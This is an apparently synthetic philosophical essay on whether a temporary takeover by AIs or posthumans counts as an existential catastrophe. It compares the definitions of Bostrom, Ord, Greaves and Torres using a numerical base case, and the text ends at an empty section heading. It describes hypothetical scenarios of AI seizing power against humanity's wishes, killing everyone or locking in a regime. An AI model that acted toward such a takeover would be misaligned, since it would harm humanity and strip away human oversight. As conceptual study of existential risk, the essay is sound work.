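# When a Temporary Takeover by AIs or Posthumans Counts as an Existential Catastrophe

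## The question and the terms it needs

An existential catastrophe is usually defined as an event that ends humanity early or permanently destroys most of the value its future could have had. *Existential Risks* (2002), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, set out the idea and included takeover by new kinds of mind among the risks. A badly programmed superintelligence, a machine intellect far beyond ours, might seize the world and pursue the wrong goals. Or an "upload", a human mind running on a computer, might repeatedly increase its own intelligence and prevent everyone else from doing the same. Bostrom treated these as permanent outcomes, but AIs, uploads or enhanced posthumans ("successors") could also dominate, displace or absorb humanity for only a limited time. It is unclear whether that would be an existential catastrophe or only a very large one, because the usual definition requires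 a permanent loss.

In the base case, suppose that without a takeover civilisation would last one million years and realise one unit of value each year. Let v(t) be the value flow, the value realised per year at time t. The value of the future is the sum of that flow, one million units. Now suppose successors take control, and v(t) drops to zero for 100 years before returning to one for the rest of the million years. The end date doesn't change, so the lost century isn't made up later. The total is 999,900 units, a loss of 100 units, or one part in ten thousand. The 100 years are the transition, and everything after them is the long-run future. Restored humans, reformed successors, or some mixture could realise the value after the transition.

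One reader will say that this is an enormous catastrophe but not an existential one, since 99.99 per cent of the value arrives just as it would have. Another will say that it is plainly existential, because humanity lost its place to something else, several generations lived and died with nothing good to show for it, and nobody alive at the time could have known that the regime would last 100 years rather than for ever. Both readers accept every number in the case but disagree about what "existential" covers, and about whose point of view and what date to apply it from.

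### Scope and intensity

Bostrom's 2002 paper has a grid that sorts risks by two qualities. Scope is the size of the group at risk: one person, a local group, or the whole of humankind, in which he includes our successors. Intensity is how badly the disaster affects that group. People can recover from an endurable disaster, or at least find ways of coping. A terminal one kills them or cripples them irreversibly, so that they lose most of their potential to live the sort of life they aspire to. The two qualities give six cells, which Bostrom fills with these examples:

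| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

His global but endurable risks also include moderate global warming, worldwide recessions and, more tentatively, stifling cultural or religious eras such as the "dark ages". Such eras belong in this category even if they cover the whole globe, "provided they are transitory". His starkest example is a Nazi-style Reich that lasts for a decade. He calls it extremely horrible but endurable, because humanity could eventually recover. It could still be terminal for many individuals and for the ethnic groups the regime persecuted.

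The base case is a regime like that Reich, but lasting a century instead of a decade. Bostrom sets no limit on how long an endurable regime can last; his test is whether humanity recovers, so a century-long regime can pass it too. He also counts a lifetime prison sentence as a terminal outcome for an individual. Someone who is born and dies during the transition may be in roughly that position, so the transition can be terminal for them even if it is endurable for humankind.

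Bostrom leaves open one question about the proviso, which is whether part of what makes a future desirable is that the people now alive get to enjoy it. If so, a delay long enough for nearly all of them to die destroys much of what was desirable. He writes that, on this reading, even a smooth passage to a fully developed posthuman world eighty years from now would be a major existential risk. Anyone who adopts the reading has a reason to call a 100-year transition existential, however well things go afterwards.

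Later versions of the grid include time explicitly. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (Torres 2015) reports that in the 2008 version, an existential risk is terminal in intensity and "transgenerational" in scope, meaning that it affects every generation that could come to exist. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) split that category into trans-generational, which now means affecting numerous generations, and pan-generational, which means affecting all or almost all future ones. Severity runs from imperceptible through endurable to crushing, and an existential risk has to be at least crushing and pan-generational. At 25 years to a generation, the transition in the base case affects four generations out of 40,000. Whether that is trans-generational depends on which grid a writer is using, because it meets the 2013 definition but falls far short of the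 2008 one.

### Three definitions

Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In 2013 he changed this to a risk that threatens such life with premature extinction, or with "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential" for a desirable future. The word "premature" excludes cases where humanity dies out after realising a good part of its potential. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential".

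Ord's phrase doesn't mention permanence, but Greaves (2023) notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that he intends it as a condition. Ord's introduction supports her reading, since he says that "new dark ages" would be terrible but doesn't count them as existential catastrophes. He doesn't require the loss to be total, and includes cases where a remote chance of recovery remains, as long as most of our potential is gone and very little is left.

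Taken at face value, all three wordings imply that the base case is not an existential catastrophe, because recovery is complete and nearly all the potential survives. Two remarks in Bostrom's 2013 paper support this reading. He says that a small population scraping by in a wrecked ecosystem, with great technological capabilities unused, would be an existential catastrophe "if not reversed". He also calls a delay of even several million years before civilisation starts using the resources of the cosmos "brief", with a future of billions of years in mind. In the base case the same delay would take up the whole future, so "brief" can only mean brief relative to what follows. All three wordings have problems, especially where recovery is possible but unlikely.

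Bostrom's two definitions are of an existential risk, which is the chance of an existential catastrophe, and Ord's is of the catastrophe itself. There can be a risk without a catastrophe. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk, given what people knew at the time. Writers often confuse the two terms. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* gives the example of a pandemic model in which each pandemic has a small chance of "causing an existential risk", though the modellers must mean a catastrophe.

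Global catastrophe is a much wider category than existential catastrophe. Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, quoted by Convergence Analysis, use "global catastrophic risk" loosely for anything that might inflict "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale". The review article *Extinction of the human species* says that the term has no single precise definition and that only some global catastrophes would lead to extinction. This vagueness matters little here, because a century in which successors rule and nothing of value gets done is a global catastrophe on any definition. The dispute is over whether it is also an existential one.

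### What happens to humanity, and for how long

"Takeover" can mean displacement, assimilation or extinction. In displacement, successors take humanity's place or power but remain a separate population, and humans survive, though perhaps in small numbers or without power. In assimilation, successors merge humans into their own population until no separate humanity remains, which can happen without anyone dying. In extinction, the human lineage ends.

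The last of these terms is easy to misread, because by "humanity" Bostrom means Earth-originating intelligent life rather than the species *Homo sapiens*. If AIs built on Earth outlive the last biological human, humanity in his sense has not gone extinct. The result may still be an existential catastrophe of the kind he calls "flawed realization". His example is a civilisation of machines that replace us but lack consciousness, so that arguably nobody is there to enjoy its great wealth. He also denies that a change of species is a catastrophe in itself, and Greaves agrees, provided that the newcomers have what made humans matter.

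In a temporary takeover, the end of the bad period could mean something different for each of these fates. After displacement, humans can take their power back. After assimilation, there is no separate human group to take it back, so recovery has to mean that the merged population comes to live well. If biological humans have died out, only their successors can recover, and if the successors die out too, v(t) may stay at zero.

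It also matters whether domination ends or lasts. For classification, domination counts as ending only if a future worth having follows it. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) describes a totalitarian regime whose mass surveillance rules out any escape. It holds the Earth for thousands of years, until a supervolcano prevents agriculture for decades and nobody survives. Although the regime does end, Cotton-Barratt and Ord want to place the existential catastrophe at its start rather than at the eruption, because once the regime was in place it was only a matter of time until something wiped out humanity.

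Lasting domination is a form of lock-in, a narrowing of the long-run outcomes that remain likely. Ord sorts existential catastrophes by what gets locked in: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or an "unrecoverable dystopia" in which civilisation survives in a terrible form. A permanent takeover by bad successors could fit the third description, but a takeover that ends fits none of them. Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009) has no separate category for a temporary takeover either. It sets short-term fluctuations aside and sorts possible futures into extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity, so a temporary takeover would be an episode within one of these futures. This long-run classification may leave out something that matters, such as whether the episode decides which of the four futures comes next.

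### Why the label matters

Many writers give existential risks priority over disasters from which humanity recovers. The standard argument comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes at length. Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the second difference was very much greater, because all later history is lost if the last one per cent die too. If the survivors rebuild, the 99 per cent war is like the base case in that a future follows the horror.

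Bostrom estimates that at least 10^16 human lives of normal length lie ahead if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. Cutting existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point (10^-8) is then worth 100 million lives in expectation. He derives a rule of thumb called maxipok from calculations like this. It says to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", which is any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

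If the century under bad successors in the base case is not an existential catastrophe, then under maxipok it counts as an OK outcome, on a par with a century of peace, which is an uncomfortable result. Bostrom offers maxipok only as a rule of thumb and grants that there are other moral ends. But in a passage reproduced in the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk*, he argues that even the slightest effect on whether humanity eventually colonises space outweighs any effect on when it does so. For standard utilitarians, he says, reducing existential risk should be priorities one to four. A transition that only delays colonisation therefore matters less than anything that changes whether it happens. Thorstad (2022) argues in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that high estimates of existential risk tend to weaken the case for giving its reduction such priority.

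The label also affects how people prepare. Ord stresses that existential risks allow no second chances, so humanity has to rely on foresight instead of learning from its mistakes as it normally would. If a takeover ends, someone is left who can learn from it, but this is of little help to planners who cannot tell in advance whether a takeover will end.

The base case is simple because it assumes full recovery on a known date, with nothing different afterwards. Classifying a takeover without those guarantees takes five steps.

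1. Choose a definition of existential catastrophe, and in particular decide whether the loss has to be permanent.
2. Decide whose future counts: that of people now alive, of the human species, or of successors too.
3. Compare the value lost during the transition with the value of the whole future.
4. Ask whether the long-run future comes out the same as it would have without the transition.
5. Judge the case again from the standpoint of someone who does not yet know how it ends.

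## Choosing a definition

Greaves's survey of definitions (a 2023 working paper, published in *The Monist* in 2024) sorts them into four families, which define an existential catastrophe as an extinction, a loss of value as events turn out (ex post), a loss of expected value as judged beforehand (ex ante), or a loss of potential. The base case is not an existential catastrophe under any of the four if humans survive it and everyone knows the successors will be gone after 100 years. The definitions classify a takeover differently when recovery is uncertain, or when the century is so terrible that its badness is comparable in size to the value of the rest of the future.

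### Extinction

Extinction is the easiest definition to apply, because people can agree that it has happened without agreeing about what is valuable. But Greaves thinks that "the extinction of the human species" needs refining. Like Bostrom, she excludes a late extinction and a mere change of species. Her refined definition is the premature extinction of Earth-originating life that is both intelligent and sentient. Bostrom's wording includes "intelligent" but not "sentient", which matters if machines that feel nothing take over and replace humanity, because intelligent life then continues but intelligent, sentient life has ended. Greaves allows an exception for unfeeling machines that go on to create large numbers of other beings with good lives.

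Suppose the last human in the base case dies in year 50, and sentient successors bring about the recovery in year 100. The takeover is then an existential catastrophe if the definition is about the human species, but not if it is about intelligent, sentient life.

Both versions leave out too much. Successors could keep humanity alive but miserable for the whole million years without causing extinction. The versions also exclude some of Greaves's own examples, such as a population stuck at subsistence for good after a nuclear war and a totalitarian regime that never ends. The forum post *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* objects that it is odd to call a loss "existential" when civilisation lasts until the end of the universe but with less welfare than it could have had. Greaves has some sympathy with this complaint about the word, but she points out that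 the wider concept would still need a definition under any other name.

### Loss of value, judged afterwards

The other families use extinction as a benchmark and count an event as existential if it is roughly as bad as premature extinction or worse. In the ex post version, this means any event that destroys a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Greaves measures that value by what the world would lose if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. This excludes value that doesn't depend on humanity. Suppose humanity's future would add one million units of value, and aliens whom we never meet will realise five million whatever happens on Earth. Human extinction would destroy all of the value that counts under this measure, though only a sixth of the value in the universe. The benchmark relies on premature extinction being enormously bad. Greaves assumes this for simplicity,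 and says that anyone who disagrees would need a different benchmark.

Ex post, the base case loses 0.01 per cent of the future's value, which is not a large fraction. How hopeless things looked during the century makes no difference, which is awkward. Greaves imagines an AI-assisted totalitarian takeover that seems almost sure to last for ever. People speaking soon afterwards would naturally call it an existential catastrophe, but under this definition they could only say that it probably was one, because it might still turn out to be short. The definition can still be used for planning, because existential risk is a matter of probability and anything that makes such a takeover less likely reduces it.

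Trivial acts can also be existential catastrophes ex post. Suppose someone helps a stranger across the road, which changes who is later born and leads, a century later, to a permanent tyranny. Greaves finds it a little strange, but not obviously wrong, to call the help an existential catastrophe. Refusing to help was just as likely to end in disaster, so calling it one gives nobody a reason to behave differently.

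One could avoid the result by counting only the harm contained in the event itself, as the deaths in the Boxing Day tsunami are part of the tsunami. Greaves rejects this rule because most of the harm from extinction or a lasting tyranny comes in the years that follow. The rule would be especially bad for transitions, since it would count the bad century but leave out its effects on the future.

### Loss of expected value

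Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Greaves's test for an existential catastrophe has this general form:

E[V, p] − E[V, p_C] > α × (E[V, p] − E[V, p_X])

V is the value of a possible history of the world. The letter p stands for the probabilities an evaluator assigns to those histories at a given time, and E[V, p] is the average of V weighted by those probabilities. C is the event being judged, and p_C is what p becomes supposing that C happens. X is the immediate, painless extinction of humanity, and p_X is what p becomes supposing that X happens. The left side is the expected value lost through C, and the bracket on the right is the expected value lost through extinction. The fraction α sets how large the first loss must be relative to the second. Greaves suggests 90 per cent and says that 50 per cent would also be reasonable. She accepts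 this vagueness because the concept is vague in the same way.

Suppose that before the takeover, people in the base case think a takeover is so unlikely that they expect almost all of the million units. Extinction would take away everything they expect, so C has to take away more than 900,000 units to be existential at the higher threshold, and more than 500,000 at the lower. If everyone knows that the takeover will end after a century, it takes away 100 units.

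In Greaves's test case *Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch*, a totalitarian regime takes over the world. Its structure and technology make it highly likely to last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1 per cent chance that somebody overthrows it. With the numbers of the base case, the future after the takeover has a 1 per cent chance of being worth 999,900 units and a 99 per cent chance of being worth none. Its expected value is 9,999 units, so the takeover has removed 990,001 units, or 99 per cent. This makes the takeover existential at both the 50 and 90 per cent thresholds, even if somebody does overthrow the regime in year 100, because the calculation uses the probabilities that people had at the start. Greaves concludes that an event can be existential just by shifting a great deal of probability from very good futures to very bad ones. This takeover counts as existential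 if its chance of ending is below about 10 per cent at the 90 per cent threshold, or below about 50 per cent at the 50 per cent threshold.

The thresholds are far apart. Convergence Analysis would amend Ord's definition to require the loss of "the vast majority" of humanity's potential, which is closer to 90 per cent. The choice matters little if few likely futures lie between the thresholds. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) quotes Bostrom's remark that the concept is most useful if likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. The paper argues that likely futures don't divide this way, partly because different groups may split up the future's resources and use them differently. If so, a takeover that reduced the future's value by 60 per cent is a realistic case, and whether it was existential would depend on the choice of α.

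### Which probabilities to use

Greaves prefers to interpret p as evidential probabilities, meaning how likely each history is given all the evidence the evaluator has at the time. To assess an event, she works out what these probabilities would be on the supposition that it happens. She doesn't rely on observing how far the event lowers them, because extinction would leave no evaluator whose probabilities could fall.

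The usual way to do this is conditioning, which discards every history in which the event doesn't happen and scales up the probabilities of the rest. Her case *Secret lock-in* shows a difficulty with it. A dictatorship takes over the world, and people go on hoping to overthrow it in their lifetimes. Only its inner core knows that AI technology has made it permanent. Everyone else thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it is permanent, so they expect about 900,000 units of value. Then they find convincing proof that it is. Conditional on that discovery, they expect almost nothing, so the discovery passes the test for an existential catastrophe. This seems wrong, because the catastrophe happened when the dictatorship took over, and the discovery only revealed it.

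Greaves's solution is counterfactual imaging, which some decision theorists use to separate what an act causes from what it is merely evidence for. It takes each history in which the event doesn't happen and moves its probability to histories that could have resulted if the event had happened. Finding proof of a lock-in doesn't cause one, so a breakable regime would still have been breakable if someone had found misleading proof that it wasn't. The chance of lock-in therefore stays at 10 per cent, people still expect about 900,000 units, and the discovery isn't a catastrophe.

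Imaging also answers an objection to expected-value definitions in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021). If the probabilities are subjective, Carlsmith says, the news that the universe is much smaller than we thought could be an existential catastrophe. Imaging avoids this result because learning the size of the universe doesn't change its size. He also thinks such definitions need a standard for how carefully someone has to assess the probabilities, such as thinking about them for six months. Evidential probabilities set that standard in principle, although perhaps nobody can meet it in practice.

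Greaves's other candidate for p is objective chance, at the level at which people ordinarily describe the world. Chances at the level of particle physics would be unsuitable because, if that physics is deterministic, whatever happens had probability one all along, and no event ever changes the expected value. In the ordinary sense, however, a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads, and President Kennedy could put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". With chances of this kind, an existential catastrophe is a large drop in expected value over time. This definition correctly places the catastrophe in *Secret lock-in* at the takeover, because the chance of recovery falls then and the discovery doesn't lower it further.

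Whether a temporary takeover counts as an existential catastrophe can depend on whether the definition uses evidential probabilities or objective chances. Suppose that the successors depend on a component that they cannot replace and that will wear out after 100 years, but nobody knows this, and the probability of recovery given the evidence is 1 per cent. The takeover is then an existential catastrophe if the definition uses evidential probabilities, but not if it uses objective chances, because the regime was always going to fail. Greaves leans towards evidential probabilities, arguing that it is hard to say which level of description should supply the objective chances, since psychology, social science and chemistry are all well above the level of particles.

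With evidential probabilities, the formula gives an odd result in hindsight. Historians in year 150 are already certain that the takeover happened, so supposing that it happened doesn't change their probabilities, and the left side of the formula is zero. Greaves answers that they should use the probabilities from before the takeover. They can then say that it was an existential catastrophe when it occurred, even though they know that it ended.

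### Loss of potential

Most writers on the subject, including Bostrom and Ord, use the term "potential" instead of "expected value". Ord deliberately doesn't define "potential" precisely, but he mentions two ways to do so.

One definition identifies humanity's potential with the value of the best future still open to it. On the first day of the base case, the best possible future is one in which the successors hand back power the next morning, so hardly any potential has been lost. The trouble is that the same holds for *Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch*, where the best possible future still includes an overthrow. Greaves adds that, strictly speaking, perhaps nothing ever becomes impossible, since a quantum fluctuation could bring humanity back from extinction atom by atom. Carlsmith makes the related point that very good futures remain "open" to a totalitarian regime or to AI systems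 if they wanted them, just as he could jump out of a window, though he won't. He therefore considers only the paths that civilisation could "realistically" take, which reintroduces probability.

Ord also suggests defining humanity's potential as the expected value of the future if humanity were to follow the best possible policy. Greaves objects that people fear many existential catastrophes because humanity won't follow that policy. If one assumes good conduct throughout, the calculation leaves out permanent dictatorships. The definition works even worse for a takeover by successors. Ord intends "humanity" to include any new kinds of moral agent that we give rise to. If the successors are such agents, they would step down at once under the best policy, so hardly any takeover could destroy humanity's potential, however cruel the successors were. If only the conduct of humans counts, a takeover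 that left humans powerless could destroy nearly all of that potential.

Greaves concludes that "potential" should just mean expected value, and that the two families of definition are then equivalent. She sees nothing wrong in principle with the word, which has the advantage that most writers already use it.

### Whether the loss has to be permanent

Greaves prefers the expected-value test with the added condition that the loss be *permanent*. She adds this condition because of a case called *Short-lived astronomical suffering*. In the 21st century, a powerful sadist creates an enormous number of people whose lives are nothing but torture, more people than are expected to live from 2200 onwards. The victims have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 everything returns to normal. If there are enough victims, the loss is as great as that from extinction, so without the permanence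 condition the test would classify it as existential.

Greaves admits that the sadist's century is unrealistic, and she might exclude it for that reason. In the dangers people worry about, expected welfare stays low for the whole of the future. She offers permanence as a way to focus on those dangers, and doesn't claim that a short disaster can't be as bad as a long one. But a temporary takeover also ends, as the sadist's century does, so requiring permanence could decide whether it counts as an existential catastrophe.

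Greaves distinguishes two readings of this definition in a footnote, and what the definition settles depends on which one we use. On the fixed-date reading, we count the value of the future from before the event, and the loss is permanent if it remains true forever that a large fraction of that value is gone. On the every-date reading, we count again from each later date, and the loss is permanent only if a large fraction of the remaining future's value is missing every time.

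Suppose that v(t) in the base case falls to minus 9,999 instead of zero, stays there for 100 years and then returns to one. The loss is 10,000 units a year, or one million in all, so the future as a whole is worth exactly nothing, as if humanity had gone extinct on the first day. The loss counted from the first day is therefore total, and no later event changes that, so it is permanent on the fixed-date reading. If we count from year 50 instead, about half of the remaining value is missing. If we count from year 100, none is missing, because the remaining 999,900 units arrive just as they would have without the takeover. The loss therefore isn't permanent on the every-date reading, and the takeover isn't existential.

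The every-date reading is closer to the ordinary use of "permanent", but it is very strict. If the successors ruled for 990,000 years and the last 10,000 went well, 99 per cent of the future's value would be lost, but the loss would not be permanent on this reading because nothing would be missing from year 990,000 onwards. Torres raises the same objection to "permanent" in Bostrom's definition, which excludes a civilisation that is crippled for millions or even billions of years and then recovers. The fixed-date reading avoids this problem, but then the word adds almost nothing to the definition. Any loss that nobody makes up later is permanent, so the sadist's century would again count as existential. A third option is to require that a large fraction be missing from most later dates, though not all. That would exclude the sadist's century and include the 990,000-year regime, but it would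 add another arbitrary threshold.

Vasco Grilo, in a 2024 forum post on Greaves's paper, welcomes the permanence condition because it excludes temporary losses. His example is human extinction followed by the evolution of another intelligent species, which he expects to take 132 million years on average after an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs. With a billion habitable years left, he puts the chance that no such species ever evolves at about 0.05 per cent. That estimate is based on a single evolutionary history and an assumption of even odds that intelligence returns before the next comparable impact. Even if the estimate is right, a definition doesn't need the permanence condition to exclude his example, because 132 million years is about 13 per cent of a billion, which is below both of Greaves's thresholds. Grilo is also less optimistic about AI, and thinks that if a malevolent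 AI caused the extinction, another species would have a negligible chance of ever controlling the future.

A definition must also specify when permanence is judged. Cotton-Barratt and Ord challenge Bostrom's definition with the example of a regime from which humanity has only a slight chance of escape. It seems wrong to deny that entering the regime is an existential catastrophe, since the reasons for avoiding it are the same as for an existential catastrophe. But if humanity does escape, it is very odd to call the loss permanent. Greaves's definition avoids the contradiction only if permanence is also judged by what people could expect at the start. Then, with a 1 per cent chance of recovery in year 100, the expected value flow in every later year is 0.01 instead of one. Since 99 per cent of the expected value is missing from every later year, the takeover is existential on both readings,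 even if the regime later falls.

### Escape as a "eucatastrophe"

Cotton-Barratt and Ord drop the requirement of permanence and define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, based on objective probabilities. An escape from the regime is then a separate event, an existential eucatastrophe, which they define as an event after which there is much more expected value than before. They give the origin of life as a past example. Tolkien coined the word "eucatastrophe" for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale.

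Greaves describes *Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch* the same way if the escape succeeds. In the base case, the takeover cuts the expected value from one million units to 9,999, and the overthrow raises the remaining value to 999,900. This explains why, given the evidence at the time, preventing the takeover was worth almost any sacrifice, and why the takeover ultimately did far less harm than people had reason to expect.

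But it leaves open how to classify the transition. The takeover gets one label and the overthrow gets another. If one treats the whole century as a single event whose end is certain, the loss is 100 units in a million and neither label applies. So the verdict depends on where the event being judged stops, which the definition doesn't specify.

The two labels also fit only unexpected recoveries. If recovery had been 95 per cent likely from the start, the takeover would have cut the expected value by about 5 per cent and the overthrow would have restored about as much. Both changes would be too small for the labels to apply.

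Both definitions measure a change against the expected value at the time, so a small absolute change can count as large once most of that value has been lost. Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept that losing the last hope of escape would be a second existential catastrophe. In the example, this reduces expected value by about 10,000 units, roughly a hundredth of the reduction caused by the takeover. Greaves counts an increase as a eucatastrophe if it is comparable to the existing expected value. Raising the chance of escape from 1 to 2 per cent would double the expected value and so might qualify, even though humanity would still be 98 per cent likely to stay under the regime for good. She notes that the definition could instead require an increase of many times the existing value.

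The takeover was an existential catastrophe given what people could expect when it happened, but the transition was not, because we judge it by what was lost in the end.

### Verdicts on the base case

People deciding what to prevent need an expected-value definition, because they have to act before they know how a takeover ends. An ex post definition suits historians, who want to know how much of the future was lost to the takeover. In both versions of the base case below, humans survive, v(t) is zero for 100 years, and recovery is then complete. The versions differ only in how likely that recovery was at the start.

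| An existential catastrophe is | Recovery certain | Recovery 1% likely | What speaks for the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life | No | No | It is clear, and needs no agreement about value |
| Loss of a large fraction of value, ex post | No: the loss is 0.01% | No, though nobody can be sure until the end | It measures the actual damage |
| Loss of a large fraction of expected value, on the evidence | No | Yes: the loss is 99% | It fits the reasons people have for preventing a takeover |
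| The same, by objective chances | No | Yes, if 1% was the real chance | The verdict doesn't depend on what anyone knows |
| Permanent loss of expected value (Greaves's preference) | No | Yes, if permanence is judged at the start | On the every-date reading, it leaves out short spikes of suffering |
| Loss of potential, as the best future still possible | No | No | It is simple, and close to the ordinary meaning of "potential" |
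| Loss of potential, as expected value under the best policy | No | No, if the best policy would end the regime | It separates what humanity could achieve from what it is likely to do |

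## Deciding whose future counts

All these verdicts assume that humans survive the takeover. If humans die out in year 50 and only the successors recover, realising one unit a year from year 100, the future is still worth 999,900 units. But someone who counts only *Homo sapiens* would call this a total loss, because all of those units go to the successors.

Finneron-Burns observes in *‘Humanity’* that philosophers use that word in many different ways. There are at least five populations whose future one might measure. In the takeover considered here, the successors seize power today, against humanity's wishes, and hold it for 100 years. The table shows whether this is an existential catastrophe for each population, judged by the value actually lost.

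| Whose future counts | Humans recover | Only successors remain, and they live well | Only machines that feel nothing remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens* | No | Yes | Yes |
| People now alive | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Humanity and the descendants it chooses | No | Yes | Yes |
| Earth-originating minds with moral standing | No | No | Yes, unless the machines create others who live well |
| All value in the universe | No | No | Yes, unless much of the value arises elsewhere |

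Most of the dispute is about the middle column, where humanity is gone and its successors flourish. The row for people now alive is unusual because nothing after year 100 affects it.

### People now alive

Someone with 40 years left to live would spend all of them under the successors. That person would lose their whole future to the takeover, even though civilisation would lose only 0.01 per cent of its own.

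Bostrom counted this way, without endorsing it, when he remarked in 2002 that even a smooth transition would be an existential catastrophe if it came late, since most people now alive would miss their chance to become posthuman. He allows two exceptions: a breakthrough in life extension, and the widespread use of cryonics, which means freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later. Either could also change the verdict on the base case. If people now alive could be preserved through the century and revived in year 100, they would lose very little.

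Counting only what people now alive would lose is a poor basis for a definition, because it doesn't distinguish a temporary takeover from a permanent one. Someone who dies in year 40 of a regime loses the same amount whether it lasts 100 years or forever. The verdict also depends on which generation applies the definition. A takeover that begins 200 years from now takes nothing from people alive today, however long it lasts, but it would be existential for the people living then.

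Some philosophers think our reasons to care about humanity's survival are personal. Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, argues that from an impersonal point of view it doesn't matter exactly when humanity disappears. He says people reasonably want successors who will think about them and their work. Handfield, in *A good exit*, also finds that the main reasons for prolonging the species are partial, and that they will come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He expects any impartial reasons to eventually switch to favouring an earlier end. If Lenman is right, how much a takeover destroys depends partly on how interested the successors are in us. People would get some of what they wanted if the machines kept up our libraries and carried on our sciences, but they would get none of it if the machines wiped the record.

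### Humanity and its descendants

Greaves asks why human extinction would be so much worse than the extinction of another species, and gives two reasons. Humans are highly sentient, with a greater capacity for well-being than most animals. They are also intelligent enough to have developed technology that greatly raised their numbers and living standards, and they alone have any realistic prospect of settling beyond the Earth. But another kind of being could be just as sentient and intelligent. If such beings replaced us as the dominant species, her reasons for considering our extinction a catastrophe would no longer apply. Her argument is the same whether we built these beings or they arose by mutation in a competing species.

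Greaves claims only that replacement *need not* be a catastrophe, and only from an impartial point of view. Someone with a special concern for humans can accept the argument and still mourn them. She extends the impartial view in a footnote, where she says that one fundamentally wants large numbers of beings with high welfare throughout the long future, and that a sentient ruling species is only one way to get them. She therefore makes an exception for unfeeling machines that create others who live well. If such machines displaced humanity, did nothing of value for a century, and then filled the world with happy creatures, the loss would again be 100 units in a million. The exception is sound, but it raises the question of why machines with no welfare of their own would create such creatures.

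Some theorists think humanity has value for its own sake, beyond the welfare of the people in it. On that view, something is lost even if the successors live better than we would have. In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo argues against adding such values to the account of why extinction is bad. Anyone who adds them has to say how large they are. Replacement by flourishing successors would be an existential catastrophe only if the value of humanity as such were comparable to the whole million units of welfare.

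Ord instead counts new moral agents as part of humanity, because humans are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons and arguments. Successors who feel a great deal but cannot be moved by argument would pass Greaves's test but might fail Ord's, and the results would be reversed for successors who reason well about morality but feel nothing.

Michael Aird, in a post for Convergence Analysis, points out that moral agents might also exist without our help. Another intelligent species could evolve on Earth after we died out or left for other planets, and there may be intelligent life elsewhere. Defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of the potential for value in the universe would include them all. Aird rejects this definition because of what it implies. In the earlier example of the aliens, human extinction wouldn't be an existential catastrophe because it destroys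 only a sixth of the value in the universe, but the ruin of those aliens would be one, even if it had no effect on us.

He settles for the potential of "humanity (or its 'descendants')", and accepts the odd implication that an existential catastrophe might not be very bad, or bad at all, because someone else might make good use of our part of the universe. He prefers "descendants" to Bostrom's "Earth-originating intelligent life", which would also cover a species that evolved here independently after we were gone.

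AIs built by humans could count as descendants under Aird's wording, and they are part of humanity under Ord's if they are moral agents. Neither definition requires humans to have wanted them as heirs, so an AI that murdered everyone could count as humanity if it had the right properties. Adding the word "chosen" avoids this result, but it makes the value of the future depend on how the successors gained control. Their 999,900 units would all count if humans had willingly handed over the world, but none would count if they had taken it by force, even though their lives would be equally good in both cases.

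### Kinds of extinction

Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, warns that people who agree we must avoid human extinction may hold opposite views. Some want to preserve our species, while others would be content, or even pleased, to see a better species replace it.

Torres (2023) separates these views in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* by distinguishing three kinds of extinction. Terminal extinction happens if *Homo sapiens* disappears for ever. Final extinction happens if we also leave no successors. Normative extinction happens if we do leave successors but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness. Suppose a badly designed AI kills everyone and spends the rest of time making paperclips. This is terminal extinction but not final extinction, because the AI has succeeded us. It is also normative extinction if the AI will only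 ever care about paperclips.

Torres complains that many transhumanists (who want to use technology to transform human nature) and longtermists (who give great weight to the far future) care only about final and normative extinction, and don't mind what becomes of *Homo sapiens* if the right successors exist. Bostrom's and Greaves's definitions do permit this view, but people who use such definitions aren't necessarily indifferent to those who would die. Nearly everyone agrees that killing them would be terrible, and the definition only settles whether it would also be an existential catastrophe.

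These three kinds don't separate displacement from assimilation. Torres describes genetically modified posthumans who emerge from our own species, and a distinct line of intelligent machines. If the last members of *Homo sapiens* then die out, either case is terminal but not final extinction. In a comment on Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, Torres does mark the difference, using "phyletic extinction" for the case in which *Homo sapiens* itself becomes a new posthuman species. This fits assimilation, since a population can change in this way without anyone being killed. However, the same comment defines "terminal extinction" as leaving no successors, which the 2023 article calls "final" extinction.

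Terminal extinction can't be temporary, because it means that the species has disappeared forever. If the successors re-created *Homo sapiens* from stored DNA in year 100, terminal extinction would not have occurred. Normative extinction, however, could be temporary. If machines without consciousness ruled for a century and then became conscious, or were replaced by conscious beings, that century would have been a period of normative extinction.

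### Why extinction would be bad

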